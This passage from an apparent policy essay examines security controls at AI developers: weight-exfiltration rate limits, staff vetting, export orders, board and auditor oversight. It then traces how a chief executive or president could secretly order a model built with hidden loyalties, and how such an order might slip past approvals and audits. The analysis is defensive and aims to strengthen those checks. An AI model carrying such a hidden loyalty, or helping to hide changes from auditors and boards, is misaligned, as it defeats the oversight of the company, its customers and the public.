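One of the strongest measures in the draft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's character. If the weights took up one terabyte and the connection carried only 10 kilobytes a second, copying them out would take more than three years. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives, which guards can count.

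Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the attackers they describe, and they list the issue among their main open questions. They call their scheme the strongest feasible private imitation of government clearances, and say companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. *AI Security Priorities* lists vetting for access to sensitive AI as a priority, but not as one of the ten most important.

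### What developers have said about their own controls

Developers have publicly described less demanding controls. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorise access to its model weights and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. It also said the safeguards it was introducing were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted knowledge of some projects to approved staff and added fingerprint checks for some rooms.

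Those accounts are more than a year old, and both companies may have tightened their controls since. Security chiefs and engineers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, although Thiergart and colleagues note that being thanked in it doesn't imply endorsement. A company's list of controls doesn't show how often staff bypass them. An auditor could measure that by sampling transfers of model weights and checking whether the second approver looked at the request before signing.

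### Government help and the export order

In early June 2026, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. The help can include "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). Intelligence agencies may know things that no private investigator could find in public records, such as that a candidate's business partner works for a foreign intelligence service.

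A week later, on 12 June, the government took a much blunter approach. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the order on 30 June after negotiations.

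The order treated every foreign employee as the same risk. If some of them were reviewers or second approvers, it would also have removed the checks they provided. Screening by foreign background would also be a poor way to find spies. Just Security cites a 2023 estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. In a company of 1,000 researchers with the same mix, such a rule would flag about 700 people. If only one of them were a spy, it would be wrong about the other 699.

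Just Security recommends looking at conduct and contacts instead, as some American arms-export rules already do. Most staff would need only basic checks. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would face questions about regular travel, business ties and continuing contact with foreign officials. The few who could move model weights or disable safeguards would get the closest scrutiny. Companies would also log staff prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce restricted information that nobody has stored in a file.

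Alfozan's alleged contact with a Saudi royal is the kind of tie such a review should find. But he had said on a podcast that he wanted to return to Saudi Arabia one day, and many foreign engineers have similar plans and influential friends at home. A reviewer could reasonably have kept him away from the most sensitive work without thinking he was disloyal.

California law requires employers that commission an investigative report on someone to describe the inquiry, get written permission and tell the person that they can request a copy. Tom Lyons, of the anti-espionage organization 2430 Group, told senators that these rules can prevent companies from checking candidates for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation, or Congress could override parts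 of the state law for a few sensitive jobs.

Either change would make it easier to reject someone for reasons they can't see, as the BBC did on MI5's advice. The company would also depend more on the government. An administration in a dispute with a developer could delay vetting for the developer's staff or advise against people it disliked.

### Who can refuse a chief executive

All these measures rely on a company's leaders wanting them to work. Under the SL5 draft, a job's level depends on access, so a chief executive who never logs into the systems holding the weights could rank below the engineers who carry out her orders. The chief security officer can approve the secure areas, but in most companies ultimately answers to the chief executive.

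The US government vets some chief executives. When a contractor receives a facility clearance, as Anthropic did, federal rules require its most senior manager to hold a personal clearance at the same level. But investigators would be unlikely to find out whether that manager thinks the company's directors should be able to overrule her. Bank regulators come closer to asking executives that question, but the United States doesn't license the heads of AI companies.

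A board can dismiss a chief executive if she doesn't control its votes. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him but not enough support to make the dismissal last.

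Boards also get much of their information from the executives they supervise. A director who meets the chief executive every quarter is unlikely to hear about a secret order unless an employee or an auditor reports it.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Evaluators who work inside a company can notice rushed approvals and unexplained projects that a visitor would miss, but they can also come to rely on the goodwill of the people they are evaluating. Their independence would depend on who pays them, who can end their contracts, which records they can open without asking, and whom they can tell about what they find.

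The White House accord of 29 September goes a little further on paper. Six companies signed it, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, the Associated Press reported. A court couldn't force a company to comply, and a chief executive planning serious misconduct would have the most reason not to. The accord could still help by creating posts with clear duties, since an auditor who resigns in protest gives the public a warning it might not otherwise get.

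### An order to change a model's loyalties

A chief executive might secretly order engineers to make her company's next model favour her whenever her interests conflict with those of the company, its customers or the public, and tell them that the work is a confidential security project. Davidson and colleagues, whose argument about coups appeared earlier, consider secret loyalties of this kind a serious danger. The table traces such an order through the institutions that might stop it.

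| Check | Would it catch the order? | What would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | No, because the engineers may be honest and the executive has broken no earlier rule | Very little |
| Monitoring software | Probably not, because the work looks authorised | A record of who gave each order, with a copy outside the company |
| Two-person approval | Only if the approvers ask what the change is for | One approver whom the executive can't dismiss |
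| Refusal by staff | Possibly, if they understand the project | A protected way to report it outside the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Possibly, though a hidden loyalty may not show in tests | Proof that the model they tested is the one in use |
| Board committee | Only if it learns of the project | Its own access to records and technical advisers |
| White House accord | Not by itself | A legal duty, with penalties |

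The SL5 controls would slow her down. Only tested and signed software could run on the systems that hold the weights, so she would need help from the people who test and sign it. But those people would mainly be looking for code that might steal or damage a model. The draft also requires the company to screen training data from outside, in case an enemy has tampered with it, but here the danger would come from inside the company.

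Her most immediate obstacle would be the staff. Suppose each person who understood the project had an independent 20% chance of refusing and reporting it. With ten such people, the chance that at least one would do so is 89%. With three it falls to 49%, and with one to 20%, so she would try to tell as few people as possible. As AI takes over more research work, she may need fewer people, which would weaken human refusal as a check.

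An outside audit wouldn't depend on an employee being brave enough to speak up. The company's systems could automatically send an auditor a record of every change to the model, and the board committee could keep its own list of approved changes with the reason for each. The auditor would look for recorded changes that are missing from the committee's list. To get past this check, the executive would have to submit a false reason for approval, which a reviewer might question, or keep the change out of the records, which would require more accomplices.

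If three people understood the project, an audit with an independent 50% chance of uncovering it would raise the overall chance of detection from 49% to 74%. That gain disappears if the executive can replace the auditor before the report reaches the board. The audit contract should therefore let the auditor report directly to the committee, and only the committee should be able to end the contract.

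Approvers and auditors, whoever they report to, may read that a change will "improve the handling of confidential requests" and be unable to tell what it really does. The committee would need technical advisers who could examine the work itself, and few such people exist outside the companies. Evaluators might have to borrow them from rival developers, which would create conflicts of interest and put the company's secrets at risk.

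### The same order from a president

A president who wanted a military model to be loyal to him would need help from a company, or from officials who could alter a copy the government already held. A company could refuse, but when Anthropic kept two limits on the military's use of Claude, the Pentagon responded by designating it a supply chain risk. Another developer might decide that refusing is too risky.

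Secrecy would also remove several of the checks in the table. If the project were classified, the company's directors, auditors and embedded evaluators might not be allowed to know about it. The president sets most of the rules on security clearances and could revoke the clearances of people who objected. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the White House accord, and a president's appointee would be poorly placed to investigate the president.

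A government official who received such an order could report it to an inspector general, who investigates misconduct within an agency. But the president can dismiss inspectors general too. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

Congress would be harder to shut out. It could require agencies to send its intelligence and armed services committees a record of every change to a military model, with the reason and the name of the official who ordered it. Members don't need security clearances, so a president couldn't exclude them by revoking clearances. But they would rely on staff to interpret the records, and staff do need clearances.
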